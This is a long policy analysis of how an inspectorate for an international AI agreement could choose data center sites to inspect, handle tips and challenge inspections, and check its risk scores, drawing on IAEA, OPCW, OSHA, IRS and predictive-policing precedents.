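The IAEA's older rules set the number of inspections mainly by the type of facility and the amount and kind of nuclear material, so countries with similar facilities could expect similar treatment. Under the state-level concept, the IAEA considers each country as a whole.

Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first work out the technically plausible ways a country could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. They rank these routes and decide what inspectors should look for on each. In a country with a single reactor, one route would be to remove spent fuel and extract plutonium from it at a secret plant, so inspectors might take environmental samples at research institutes. A team for each country also evaluates all the relevant information the IAEA has, including tips from other governments, organizations and individuals. That evaluation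 determines which inspections and other checks take place.

By 2013 the IAEA had such plans for 53 countries, all of which had accepted additional rights of access. It explained the concept to its Board of Governors that September. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who defends the concept, describes the reaction as "decidedly vitriolic" in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Governments asked whether the agency could vet so much data, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it planned to use elsewhere (Carnegie Endowment, 2014). Russia objected most strongly, and Berdennikov set out its objections at a symposium in Vienna (*Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2014).

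Under the old rules, the quantity of material largely decided how often inspectors came, which left little room for politics. Berdennikov feared that the new approach would let the IAEA's staff put pressure on some countries and reward others for loyalty. The IAEA uses six factors to adapt its plans to a country. Berdennikov thought two of them, the country's cooperation and the agency's past experience there, depended on the staff's opinion. A third, the country's nuclear fuel cycle and "related technical capabilities", seemed vague enough to cover almost anything.

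The IAEA had already replied in 2013 that it assesses the factors objectively, does not use them to "rate or grade States", and makes no judgment about a country's intentions. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) added examples that others could check, such as late shipment of samples, power cuts and unresolved anomalies. But Berdennikov had a point, because the staff still have to decide how much a late shipment matters.

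Berdennikov accepted that the IAEA may use all the relevant information it has, but said this was not "a blank check". He warned that interested parties could invent accusations and that intelligence services could use the inspectors to test their own reports. Russia wanted the agency to accept outside information only if the provider submitted it officially and openly. The agency would also have to disclose the origin of any information that did not come from its own inspections, and defend that information in open discussion at the Board.

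The IAEA replied that outside tips are a very small part of its information. Each year it receives about 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports, but only about 150 reports of purchase requests, suspicious or otherwise, that suppliers turned down. Its experts assess each tip, compare it with other evidence, and raise it with the country concerned as a first step. Some tips had turned out not to be credible. The agency promised to keep the Board informed about how it uses tips but did not agree to reveal their sources.

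The small volume of tips is a weak defense, because one tip can send inspectors to a building that none of the 700,000 entries mentions. Comparing tips with other evidence is a better safeguard, although outsiders can't see how strictly the staff do it. Russia's remedy would have made planted tips much riskier for the accuser, but it would probably also have stopped most of the genuine ones.

Some countries have not accepted the additional access rights. If the IAEA found signs of secret activity in such a country, Berdennikov wanted it to ask the country for an explanation and then leave the next step to the Board. The IAEA held that it could also increase its inspections there without a Board decision, within the limits of the country's existing agreement.

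The two sides moved closer in 2014. The IAEA confirmed that the concept created no new rights or obligations, and that its analysis would focus on nuclear material rather than weapons work. Brazil, like Russia, wanted such assurances in writing, and proposed a paragraph on the IAEA's new document for that year's safeguards resolution (IAEA 2014). The final resolution, which members adopted by consensus, calls for close consultation with each country and its agreement on practical arrangements for new inspection measures. Berdennikov called this "a serious improvement" but still wanted rules on tips.

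The IAEA has since reduced its staff's discretion, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A procedure completed in 2024 estimates how long a country would need for each route to a weapon's worth of material. Routes that are shorter or involve more sensitive material get more checks. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped define a model secret plant so that staff would make these estimates consistently. By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the method in 45 countries. Almost all could expect the same number of inspections as before or fewer, and a few slightly more. The IAEA was still adapting the method for the countries where tips probably matter most, those where it has not been able to conclude that all nuclear material is in peaceful use.

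The IAEA now relies more on a country's technical capabilities, much like the OPCW's score, but this has not ended the political complaint. *Ульянов* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said in November 2026 that Western countries use the IAEA's inspection system to pressure governments they dislike. *IAEA’s politicized use of safeguards undermines its impartiality* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, carried his related charge that the agency is increasingly partial in dealing with countries like Iran. A better formula for routine inspections can't settle a dispute about how the agency treats a country already under suspicion.

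### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate procedure for suspected violations. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The requesting member has to explain its concern and provide the information behind it. The inspected member gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and it has no right to refuse the inspection.

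The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41 votes, and the accuser and the accused can't take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Afterwards the Council can consider whether a government that abused the procedure should pay some of the costs.

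A country can still obstruct an inspection after losing in the Council. It can dispute the boundary of the site and delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. It can also keep them out of sensitive rooms or refuse them entry altogether. Refusing entry would itself be a violation, but the inspectors would not find out what was inside.

No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The procedure may still have deterred some violations, but governments also have good reasons to avoid requesting one. A request is a public accusation, it may expose a source, and a clean result would embarrass the accuser. Members can instead ask each other for clarification, which commits them to much less.

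The draft AI treaty borrows from the Convention but reverses the vote:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it | Needs the consensus of the Executive Council |
| Time until access | Up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in any one country |

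The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Each additional member would add another veto. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, takes a middle course and requires 30 of 51 votes to approve an inspection. Majority rule can't work with only two main parties, so the closest equivalent to the Convention's procedure would be to let each side carry out a few challenge inspections a year without the other's consent.

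A veto would be dangerous because another article in the draft allows a single member with "credible evidence" of a violation to take protective actions as a last resort, from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues hope that fast procedures will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. But if it then vetoes an inspection, the accuser has an untested suspicion and permission to act on it. In that situation, a planted tip could do far more damage than a wasted inspection would.

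The 24-hour limit on access is also less strict than it looks. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which can help catch someone carrying out chips but won't stop an operator from deleting logs or sending a trained model out over the network. The treaty would need to require the operator to preserve records as soon as notice is given, and preferably provide for copies of the logs that the operator can't alter.

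Who does the inspecting may also matter. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, the two sides inspect each other. International institutions run only 21% of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges. This fits the idea that governments would rather admit an institution than their accuser, though 13 is a small number and the count covers what treaties provide for, not inspections that took place. To address the concern about being inspected by an accuser, the draft AI treaty requires both governments to approve the inspectors.

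### Tips in the score or in a separate quota

An AI inspectorate could include tips in a site's risk score, as it would any other warning sign. In the worked example, an unflagged site has a 0.5% chance of violation and, under proportional weighting, a 3.4% chance of inspection. A tip that is ten times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one raises the chance of violation to 4.8% and the chance of inspection to 32%. A rival that could plant one such tip would therefore have almost a one-in-three chance of getting inspectors into a site of its choice.

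Planted tips would be less effective at drawing visits away from the accuser's own sites. Ten of them, each about a different unflagged site, would lower a flagged site's inspection probability from 69% to 60%. The main danger is therefore unwanted access, which the inspectorate can limit by requiring corroboration. If a single-source tip counted for a likelihood ratio of at most 3 until independent evidence supported it, the planted tip would raise the site's inspection probability to only 10%. However, inspectors would sometimes respond too slowly to a genuine tip, which matters if the forbidden training run lasts only a few weeks.

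The alternative is to keep tips out of the score and reserve a few visits for them. The design with a 6.25% floor uses 12.5 of the 20 visits for the floor and 7.5 for targeting, and finds an average of 0.75 violations a year. If false tips used up all 7.5 targeted visits, that average would fall to about 0.15. With a cap of three tip visits a year, false tips could reduce it only to about 0.5.

The cap can also reduce detections. A visit to a flagged site adds 0.08 expected detections, while a visit to a site with two good independent signs of a violation, and so about a 50% chance of one, adds 0.4. Turning away one such tip because the three reserved visits have been used loses 0.32 expected detections, more than three false tips would waste. Inspectors should have a way to exceed the cap when the evidence is very strong, and a challenge inspection is the obvious one. A tip should get a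 reserved visit only if it brings the chance of a violation above 10%, because otherwise inspectors do better at an ordinary flagged site.

A separate quota also makes it harder to tell which visits followed a tip, provided inspectors announce all visits in the same way. With the 6.25% floor, unflagged sites receive 11.25 lottery visits a year. If all three tip visits also went to unflagged sites, a government that saw inspectors arrive at one could infer only a 21% chance (3 ÷ 14.25) that someone had informed on it. Without a floor, it would know there had been a tip and could start looking for the informant.

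AI proposals leave most of these choices open. The challenge article by Scher and colleagues requires "credible information" but contains no test of credibility or rule on corroboration. It offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues are wary of adding payment, because governments might see it as paying their citizens to defect. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action that relies on verification equipment. The same principle would suit tips, so that no government could impose a penalty based only on its own accusation.

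### Access to military sites

The Convention lets a country protect secrets during a challenge inspection through managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have inspectors pick a limited number of buildings at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion.

Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the pipes and tanks after the computers are logged off, but logging off the computers at a data center would hide what they came to see. Random selection transfers better to data centers. Suppose a military data center has 200 racks, 20 of which are running a forbidden job, and the operator lets inspectors pick any 20 at random to examine. They have an 89% chance of picking at least one of the forbidden racks. They still need to recognize the job without reading military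 data, and the confidentiality-preserving tools that Baker and colleagues describe for this purpose need more development.

Scher and colleagues concede that other members might see the lighter monitoring they propose for military and intelligence sites as unfair. More frequent visits could make up for some of the difference. If managed access cut the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the minimum annual inspection probability needed for a 5% chance of detection would double from 6.25% to 12.5%. For 20 military sites among the 200, this would add only 1.25 visits a year. But more visits wouldn't help if an operator could reliably hide the forbidden job from every inspection.

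### How much of the rule to publish

The OPCW publishes its full selection rule, so any government can calculate the chances of inspection and see that they don't depend on its alliances. The OPCW can do this because its scores use no secret information. If an AI inspectorate published scores that included tips, a site's inspection probability might jump from 3.4% to 32% with no change in the register, and its government would immediately know that someone had informed on the site. Publishing the weights without the scores would protect informants better, but operators would still learn which warning signs are most worth hiding.

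An inspectorate could instead publish the floor and keep the weights secret. This preserves the deterrent effect of announcing a minimum in advance, and governments could check for themselves whether the inspectorate was keeping to it. A country with 60 sites and a 6.25% floor should receive at least 15 visits in four years on average, so a total of four or five would be suspicious. Governments could not check whether the targeting was fair, however. If one country received eight visits a year and its rival four, the first could not tell whether the difference was due to evidence or bias.

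Outside auditors could check this if they saw the weights and the tips. Before each draw, the inspectorate could publish a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Auditors could later confirm that the inspectorate had used those weights, kept to the cap on tip visits, and not let one government's tips crowd out another's. But more people would see the intelligence, so governments might share less of it.

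Audits also don't reassure people who distrust the auditors. The IAEA keeps its country plans internal, and in August 2014 it said that auditors from outside the safeguards department review its procedures. Two months later, Berdennikov still complained that members had to trust the staff's choice of information. The audits might have been more persuasive if the inspected governments had helped choose the auditors.

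A reasonable compromise would be to publish the floor, the drawing method, the part of the score that comes from the register, and the cap on tip visits. Only the tips and the decisions based on them would stay secret. A small group of auditors acceptable to both the main accusers and the main accused would review them. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such group. It gives full information to the United States and China, which could check on each other, but every other member would have to accept inspections based on evidence that only those two governments and the inspectorate could see.

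## Checking the scores against inspection results

Auditors can confirm that inspectors applied the risk scores as agreed, but not that the scores are accurate. The obvious test of accuracy is to compare the scores with what inspectors find. This works poorly if inspectors visit only sites chosen by score, because nobody then learns what happened at the other sites.

### What targeted visits leave out

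In the worked example, 10% of flagged sites and 0.5% of unflagged sites are in violation. If the warning signs were worthless, 10% of the unflagged sites would be in violation too, making 20 violations in all instead of 2.9. Inspectors who visited only the 20 flagged sites would find 1.6 violations a year on average in both cases, so they could not tell from their results whether the scores were useful.

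Targeted visits can still test part of a score. If the 10% figure is right, inspectors making 14 visits a year to flagged sites should find about 5.6 violations in five years, and the chance of finding one or none is only about 2%. Finding so few would be good evidence that the scores exaggerate the risk at flagged sites, but it would not show whether those sites are riskier than the rest.

An inspectorate can also mislead itself if it measures success by the share of visits that find something. The Conversable Economist blog post *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) describes this problem at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS gives a lot of weight to how easily it can prove wrongdoing, so it audits many low-income people whose errors show up in a computer check. Ten audits of very rich people might find nothing nine times and $500,000 once. Data center inspectors who wanted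 a high success rate would similarly look for errors in the register, which are easy to prove, rather than hidden training runs.

### Weighting each result by its inspection probability

If inspectors visit one in ten sites of some kind and find one violation, a reasonable guess is that there are ten. The same reasoning works when every site has a different inspection probability:

estimated violations = sum over violations found of 1 ÷ (inspection probability × detection probability)

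Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. A violation at a site with an inspection probability of 10% and a detection probability of 80% has an 8% chance of entering the sum, and when it does, it counts as 12.5 violations, so on average it contributes exactly 1. This holds however bad the risk scores are, because the formula uses only the detection probability and the inspection probabilities, which inspectors set themselves.

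With 14 visits to flagged sites and 6 to unflagged ones, the inspection probabilities are 70% and 3.3%. A violation found at a flagged site counts as 1.8, and one found at an unflagged site counts as 37.5. The estimates average 2.9, the true number. If inspectors corrected only for missed violations and not for the unequal inspection probabilities, they would estimate a rate of about 7% for the whole list instead of 1.45%.

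The estimate is very noisy. Inspectors would find a violation at an unflagged site in only about 2.4% of years. In those years the estimate jumps to about 40, compared with an average of about 2.0 in all other years. A single year's figure is therefore close to useless, and even a five-year average needs a wide margin of error. A higher floor reduces the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier.

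The correction fails for sites that have no chance of being inspected. Inspectors never find violations there, so there is nothing to weight, and no formula can recover what was missed. An inspectorate that visited only flagged sites would estimate 2.0 violations on average whether the unflagged sites had none or 18.

Visits prompted by a tip cause a smaller problem, because nobody knows in advance how likely a tip is. Inspectors should report those findings separately and base the estimate only on sites selected in the draw. They also have to record each site's inspection probability before the draw, because it may be impossible to reconstruct a year later, when the scores have changed.

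### What a clean record can rule out

The six floor visits will usually find no violations. If a share *r* of the unflagged sites is in violation and visits never miss a violation, the chance of six clean visits is (1 − *r*)<sup>6</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 39%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 39% of the unflagged sites (70 of the 180) could still be in violation after six clean visits.

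| Clean visits to unflagged sites | Years at six a year | Highest violation rate still possible, if visits never miss | If visits find 80% of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 39% | 49% |
| 30 | 5 | 9.5% | 12% |
| 60 | 10 | 4.9% | 6.1% |

The figures for 5 and 10 years assume that the violation rate stays the same. Even then, five years of clean visits only just rule out a violation rate at unflagged sites as high as the 10% at flagged ones. If visits find 80% of violations, ruling this out takes 36 clean visits, or six years. Confirming that the rate is no higher than 0.5% would take about 600 clean visits, or 100 years at six a year.

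Finding a violation at an unflagged site is much stronger evidence about the scores than a year without one. Inspectors are about 16 times as likely to find at least one violation in six visits to unflagged sites if the violation rate there is 10% as they are if it is 0.5%. So a single violation at an unflagged site should make an inspectorate seriously doubt its scores.

### Better targeting of US workplace inspections

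Domestic inspectorates have much larger samples. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners cover about 8 million US workplaces and visit less than 1% of them each year. From 1999 to 2014, one OSHA program combined a targeted list with a lottery, which allowed researchers to measure the effects of inspections.

Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software chose which ones to inspect at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) compared the workplaces the software chose with those it did not. Their sample contains 16,141 entries from the lists for 2001 to 2010, and some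 workplaces appear in several years.

Johnson and colleagues found that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over five years, a reduction of 9%. Their preregistered main analysis gave weaker evidence, with selection for inspection reducing injuries by 3% and the result narrowly missing statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, calls the result "highly suggestive". Part of the gap between the 9% and 3% estimates comes from how the analyses treat workplaces that were not selected in the lottery but were inspected later. The researchers put the share of such workplaces at 28% by the end of the fourth year after the list year.

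They then asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of visits, if it had chosen differently from its lists:

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's actual choices |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by a statistical model | 2.1 times |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times |

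OSHA's rule used the injury rate from a single year, two years earlier. That rate can be high because of one bad accident that the firm has since dealt with, so a four-year record is a better guide. As Conversable Economist points out, the elaborate models add little to the four-year record. An AI inspectorate would have far less data, so it has even more reason to use a simple score unless a complicated one clearly does better.

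The third rule also differs in principle from a risk score because it sends inspectors where a visit will change the most. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the researchers' summary of their study in The Regulatory Review, explains that these are not necessarily the workplaces with the worst records.

Johnson and colleagues tested their models in a way worth copying. They fitted the models to one half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits. They also fitted the models to the lists for 2001–2006 and applied them to those for 2007–2010, as OSHA would have had to do at the time. In this second test, the estimated effect of inspections at the chosen workplaces was 11–18% smaller and less certain, but it did not disappear.

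The lottery covered only workplaces already on a list, so it can't show what OSHA missed elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) warned that targeting by injury rate leads inspectors to many compliant firms. Such targeting also misses firms that report too few injuries, or whose dangerous conditions have not hurt anyone yet. As a partial remedy, OSHA each year added some workplaces that had not answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates, to check whether the reports were accurate. Inspectors under an AI agreement could similarly visit a few data centers because their declarations look unusually clean.

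### Extra random inspections in Gujarat

Random inspections performed poorly in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random but could choose the others freely. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by the research network J-PAL.

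The treated plants were more than twice as likely as the rest to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but they complied only slightly more often. Duflo and colleagues suggest that poor targeting explains this, since the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose.

Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of the regulator's choices. They estimate that half of the plants get less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, visits that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also conclude that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, so even weak information was enough to make targeting work better than random selection. The factor of three comes from the model, though, because the experiment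 did not replace chosen visits with random ones.

These results count against choosing a large share of visits at random if the aim is just to find and stop violations. They are weaker evidence against a minimum share of random visits meant to deter violations or measure compliance. Extra visits deter only if a finding has serious consequences, and a citation may not have worried many plant owners. A random visit to a clean plant is useful for measurement because it shows that the plant is clean.

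### US tax audits

The IRS separates measurement from enforcement. Its National Research Program randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year, drawing separately from each group of similar taxpayers, and examines them almost line by line. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unreported and to fit the formula that scores other returns for ordinary audits, which are narrower and aim to collect money. It doesn't use the results of ordinary audits for either purpose, so the formula isn't fitted to returns chosen by its own scores.

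Running the two programs separately costs money, because a random audit often finds nothing. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. The paper treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population of taxpayers whose true errors were known. In each simulated year, a selection rule could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit. Selection was entirely random for the first two years, and audit results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice.

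The proposed rule is a weighted lottery. It sorts returns into groups with similar predicted errors. For each audit, it draws a group, with a higher chance for groups with higher predicted errors, and then picks a return at random from that group. Every return keeps a known chance of selection, so the inverse-probability correction works. The table compares two versions of this lottery with purely targeted and purely random selection.

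| Selection rule | Unreported tax found | Average error in the estimate for all taxpayers | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Weighted lottery, strong targeting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Weighted lottery, weaker targeting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
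| Uniform random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The weighted lottery found about 5–7% less unreported tax than pure targeting, but its estimates were almost exactly right on average, though a single run could easily be off by a quarter. Pure targeting gave steadier estimates that were wrong by a similar amount each time. For deciding whether an agreement is working, a noisy estimate with an accurate margin of error is probably better, because governments can average it over several years to reduce the error, while averaging the targeted estimates would still give a wrong answer.

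Pure targeting found the most money, which Henderson and colleagues did not expect, because a rule that never explores should miss new kinds of evasion. They attribute the result to wide variation in tax returns and prediction errors, which led the rule to audit many ordinary returns anyway. They warn that this unplanned exploration may not be enough in a larger population. This test therefore supports using random audits for measurement, but not for finding more money.

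The 600 audits a year are 30 times the quota in the worked example, and the estimates were still noisy. An AI inspectorate could use the same method, but it would have to combine many years of results.

**What auditors miss.** Random sampling avoids bias in which returns the IRS examines, but examiners still overlook some errors. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, states that the IRS's statistical adjustment for undetected errors raises its estimate of the tax individuals underreported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014–2016. By that estimate, line-by-line audits find only about half of the underreported tax. The IRS has not analyzed why, and GAO wanted it to do so. In the data center example, assuming a detection probability of 0.8 when the true figure is 0.4 would halve the estimated number of violations.

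**AI in sample selection.** The IRS is also piloting AI models to choose returns for its research audits, to reduce the number of audits that find nothing. In 2024 GAO criticized the agency for incomplete documentation. By August 2025 the IRS had documented which models it considered, how it set risk levels and when to update them. But in May 2025 it had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that staff cuts have left the IRS with too few skilled employees to support or develop AI tools, which it uses for audit selection and other work. According to GAO, the agency's AI inventory listed 126 uses in June 2025 and was incomplete. If a tax agency with thousands of audits a year postpones validating its models, a small inspectorate will probably be tempted to do the same.

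### When the inspected party is a state

Employers, factory owners and taxpayers are a poor guide to governments in several ways, including how they react to the threat of inspection. A workplace just above the cutoff for OSHA's primary list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below it. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that this higher chance of inspection made uninspected workplaces safer, or that firms adjusted their reported injuries to stay below the cutoff. But the cutoffs changed from year to year, depended on injuries two years earlier, and applied to lists that OSHA did not show to the listed firms. A government with 60 data centers has far more reason to work out its chances of inspection, and the means to do so. If OSHA's firms had worked out their chances and changed their behavior in response, the estimates of what better targeting could achieve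 would not be valid.

OSHA also has injury counts for workplaces it never visits, because employers have to report them. Researchers can therefore check a score against outcomes that don't depend on inspections. Data center operators wouldn't report hidden training runs, so an AI inspectorate could check its scores only against the results of its own visits and the occasional defector or intelligence report.

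A violation rate is also less useful when a few governments make all the decisions. The IRS wants to know the average error among many millions of taxpayers, so one tax evader hardly matters. Under an AI agreement, a single violation could matter a great deal. If exactly one of the 180 unflagged sites is in violation, six visits have a 3.3% chance of including it. A review can show that the agreement has not broken down on a large scale, but it can't show that no government is cheating.

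Past inspection results are also less useful for predicting what a government will do than what employers will do. Thousands of employers don't all change their behavior in the same month, but a new leader could order violations at several data centers at once. Five years of clean inspections under the previous leader would therefore be weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

### How findings attract more visits

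If inspectors raise a site's score whenever they find something there, more visits can produce more findings, which raise the score and lead to still more visits. Critics of predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, have studied this feedback loop.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use a simple model with two neighborhoods and one police officer. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, colored by neighborhood. Every day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the neighborhood of that color. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same color.

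When both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on how many balls each had at the start, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all the time in the neighborhood with the higher rate. In a simulation using data from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, the system ended up sending all patrols to the first area, although the correct share was 56.7%.

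The same thing could happen with data centers. Suppose inspectors make 20 visits a year, starting with ten in each of two countries, and find a discrepancy on 33% of visits in the first country and 30% in the second. Each year they divide the visits in proportion to the number of discrepancies found in each country the year before. After ten years the first country gets about 14 of the 20 visits, and after twenty years about 17, even though its discrepancy rate is only slightly higher.

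Outside reports reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Ensign and colleagues added crimes reported by residents, the split was less extreme but still wrong. Discarding old records did not solve it either, since the problem arose in their Oakland simulation even though old records expired.

Their solution is to discount findings from places that get many visits. If the officer goes to one neighborhood 90% of the time, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other neighborhood. As they point out, this is a version of the inverse-probability correction. An inspectorate can instead keep all its findings and divide them by the number of visits. In the two-country example, the rates of 33% and 30% would then give the first country 10.5 visits a year, and the split would stay at that level.

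Floor visits make this correction possible. Without them, a country or type of site could drop to zero visits, leaving inspectors no discovery rate to calculate and no way to see whether it had changed. Floor visits also limit how far a feedback loop can go. To check whether one has started, inspectors can compare countries' discovery rates from floor visits alone. If a country looks much worse in the targeted visits but not in the floor visits, that may be a sign of a loop. This gap could also mean that the targeting works well there, so reviewers should look at what the targeted visits found before changing anything.

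### Harrington's two groups

Regulators also have a good reason to visit past violators more often, which is to make them comply. The economist Winston Harrington developed this argument in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain why most US firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although regulators rarely visited and seldom fined anyone.

In his model, a regulator divides firms into two groups. It visits the ordinary group rarely, and the watched group more often and with heavier fines. A firm in the ordinary group moves to the watched group when an inspection finds a violation. A firm in the watched group can return after a clean inspection, with a fixed probability. A watched firm that cheats and gets caught therefore loses its chance of release as well as paying the fine. By the deterrence threshold for the random floor, it will comply if

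chance of detection × (gain + penalty + value of the lost chance of release) ≥ gain

In this example, the penalty equals the gain from cheating. Without the third term, deterrence would require a 50% chance of detection. Each year, inspectors have a 50% chance of visiting a watched site and a 5% chance of visiting an ordinary one, which gives detection chances of 40% and 4%. A gain next year is worth 10% less to the violator than the same gain now. The table gives values in units of the gain, so cheating at a watched site is worthwhile only if the expected loss is below 1.

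| Clean visits needed for release, on average | Average years under watch | Value of the lost chance of release | Expected loss from cheating under watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

If a watched site can be released after one clean visit, the prospect of release is enough to make it comply, even though the fine alone is not. If release takes ten clean visits, it is too distant to motivate the violator, who cheats even while watched. A record that counts forever would therefore remove the incentive to improve.

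In this version of the model, a violator values release only because it can then cheat again. Inspectors take 25 years on average to catch a violator in the ordinary group. If one clean visit is enough for release, it cheats for about 25 years out of every 27. Harrington's two groups can raise compliance above what fines alone would achieve, which may be enough for air pollution but not for an agreement that a single training run could defeat.

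### How long a discrepancy should count

Closer inspection deters sites in the ordinary group better if it is a burden even for an honest operator. Frequent visits disrupt work, expose secrets and embarrass a government. Each year under watch then adds to the penalty for the original violation. Adding this burden to Harrington's model, and ignoring the discount on later years, gives a minimum length:

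years under watch ≥ (gain ÷ chance of detection − gain − penalty) ÷ yearly burden of being watched

The chance of detection here is the chance at ordinary sites, which is 8% with uniform selection in the worked example. If the penalty is 9 times the gain and a year under watch imposes a loss on the government equal to half the gain, the result is (12.5 − 1 − 9) ÷ 0.5 = 5 years.

The other consideration is evidence. A discrepancy with a likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of a violation by 10, and a clean visit with a detection probability of 0.8 multiplies them by 0.2. Two clean visits are therefore enough to bring the odds below where they started, provided that the second visit doesn't repeat the blind spots of the first. If inspectors visit a watched site with a probability of 50% a year, five years bring 2.5 visits on average. A reasonable rule for these numbers is:

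**A serious, unexplained discrepancy counts until three visits in a row have been clean, which takes six years on average.**

The rule counts visits instead of years because years without a visit provide no evidence about a site. The inspectorate must then make the visits, or it could keep a government under watch indefinitely by not visiting. If a year under watch is less of a burden than assumed here, the period has to be longer. But if the period would have to last 15 or 20 years, a heavier penalty or a higher floor would work better.

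A clean visit shows only what the chips were doing at the time, so a data center's score can recover within months. A serious discrepancy can count for six years because it is evidence about whether the operator or its government is willing to break the rules, which changes more slowly.

Small errors should not put a site under watch. If 5% of visits to compliant sites turned up something that looked serious, about six of the 200 sites would be under watch at any time. Visiting each of those sites with a probability of 50% a year, and each of the others with a probability of 10%, would take about 22 visits a year. If every mistyped serial number counted and 30% of visits found one, about 30 sites would be under watch and the inspectorate would need about 32 visits a year, or more if later visits kept finding new errors.

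The rule also has to specify whether a discrepancy counts against only the site where it occurred or against all of the owner's sites. If it counts against only the one site, a government with 60 sites can use another for its next violation. Regulators sometimes respond to a violation by inspecting other plants with the same owner, because the management may behave the same way everywhere and the extra inspections will burden it. Raising the inspection probability from 10% to 20% at all 60 of the government's sites would take six more visits a year. That is a large share of a quota of 20, so the increase should probably follow only a violation that the government itself appears to have ordered.

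Like a feedback loop, this rule sends visits to sites with earlier findings, but it does so deliberately and lets sites leave the watched group. Inspectors should still count later findings at watched sites as a rate per visit.

### A yearly review

The inspectorate could go through the following steps once a year, with staff who did not build the scores:

1. **Check the records.** For every site, there should be a score and an inspection probability dated before the draw, and for every visit a note of whether it came from the floor, the score or a tip. Leave visits without a recorded probability out of the estimates.
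2. **Look for gaps in the floor.** List any site whose inspection probability was below the promised minimum, and any floor visit that inspectors canceled or moved. Restore the minimum before the next draw.
3. **Compare predictions with findings.** With 14 visits to flagged sites, the example predicts 1.1 findings a year. Use totals for the past five years, because one year's difference is usually chance.
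4. **Estimate violations on the whole list.** Weight each finding from the draw by its inspection and detection probabilities, and publish the margin of error. If floor visits found nothing, publish the highest rate still possible instead of reporting that there were no violations.
5. **Investigate every violation at an unflagged site.** Find out which warning signs were missing and whether the operator had suppressed them.
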